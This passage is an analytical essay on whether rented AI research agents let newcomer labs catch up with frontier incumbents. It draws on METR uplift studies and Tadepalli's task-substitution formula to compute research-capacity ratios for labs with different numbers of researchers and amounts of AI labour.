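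METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested how much a better model speeds up research work. In this small pilot, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, which had a clear score. Newcomers can also rent Fable 5, but if the leaders' unreleased models are better than the public ones by a similar margin, the leaders' researchers have an advantage that newcomers can't buy.

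Knowing how to use agents for research may also be a trade secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

### A worked case

Two economics papers from the autumn of 2026 help to show when each outcome is likely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, all of which a lab has to do. People can do any task, and AI can do a share α of them. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labour, measured as the number of researchers it equals on the tasks it can do. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough for people to leave those tasks to it, research capacity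 is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which makes them complements. However much AI labour a lab buys, its capacity can never exceed:

L × (1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.61, the outer exponent is about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises a lab's capacity to at most 5.9 times (2^2.56) what its people could do alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is more than 360 times (10^2.56). These limits depend heavily on σ, which is lower when the tasks complement each other more closely. With σ at 0.3, the limits would be 2.7 and 27 times.

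Without AI, an incumbent with 200 researchers has ten times the research capacity of a newcomer with 20. The table gives the ratio, calculated from Tadepalli's formula with σ at 0.61, if the newcomer rents AI labour equal to 2,000 researchers.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Incumbent has the same AI labour | Incumbent has 10 times as much | Incumbent has 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 | 10 | 10.6 |
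| 90% | 1.6 | 10 | 30 |

When AI can do half the tasks, the gap between the two labs stays near tenfold however much they spend on agents, because both are limited by the work that only people can do. When it can do 90%, the result depends much less on the number of researchers and mainly on the amount of AI labour. Automation therefore replaces a shortage of researchers with a shortage of chips. Companies with many chips and few elite researchers, such as Amazon, would gain most, while a start-up short of both would not catch up with its rivals.

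A better unreleased model would widen the gap. If the incumbent keeps a model that can do 90% of tasks and rents out one that can do only 80%, the ratio with equal AI labour rises from 1.6 to 3.4.

The formula probably overstates newcomers' research capacity because, like Whitfill and Wu's estimates, it treats all human researchers as equally good. It assumes that any of them can do the tasks AI agents can't. If only elite researchers can do those tasks, L should count only them, and a company with 50 good engineers and no elite researchers would have a research capacity of zero.

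It also leaves out chips for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A newcomer could rent thousands of excellent agents and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues include experiment compute among the possible bottlenecks, along with the compute that runs the agents and, if AI lacks research taste, a shortage of people.

AI research may also speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, though it has been rising. Progress accelerates this way in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. If that happened, a follower with the same inputs as the leader would stay the same number of months behind, but each month would cover a larger difference in capability, so being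 six months late would be a much greater handicap than it is now.

Lifland and colleagues all forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team if it could have only one or the other. A shortage of people would no longer stop a lab that had such a system, but it would still stop everyone else until the owner rented the system out or a rival built another.

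### What a newcomer's record would have to show

The most informative case would be a company that had plenty of chips and used rented AI agents heavily, but had few or no people who had led a frontier project. If it got within a few months of the best models, that would show that agents can replace much of what elite researchers contribute to catching up. If several such companies then took the lead, a shortage of elite researchers would no longer be limiting the number of frontier labs. But if newcomers with the same chips and agents did well only when experienced people directed them, Epoch AI would be right that judgement had become more valuable.

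To judge whether AI agents had done the work of missing researchers at a company, outsiders would need to know who chose the experiments, how the company divided its compute between agents and experiments, and whether it had also trained on the agents' answers. A newcomer that relied on such training, known as distillation, could look capable on public tests without having done much research of its own. The example of Thinking Machines can't settle the question, because the company has many experienced researchers and trained its first model partly on data from other open models.

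Outsiders could also learn from using private tests to measure how many months followers are behind leaders. If rented agents help newcomers more than incumbents, the gap should shrink as agents improve, even for companies whose share of the world's chips stays the same. If incumbents gain more, the gap should widen first for companies that have to rely on public models.
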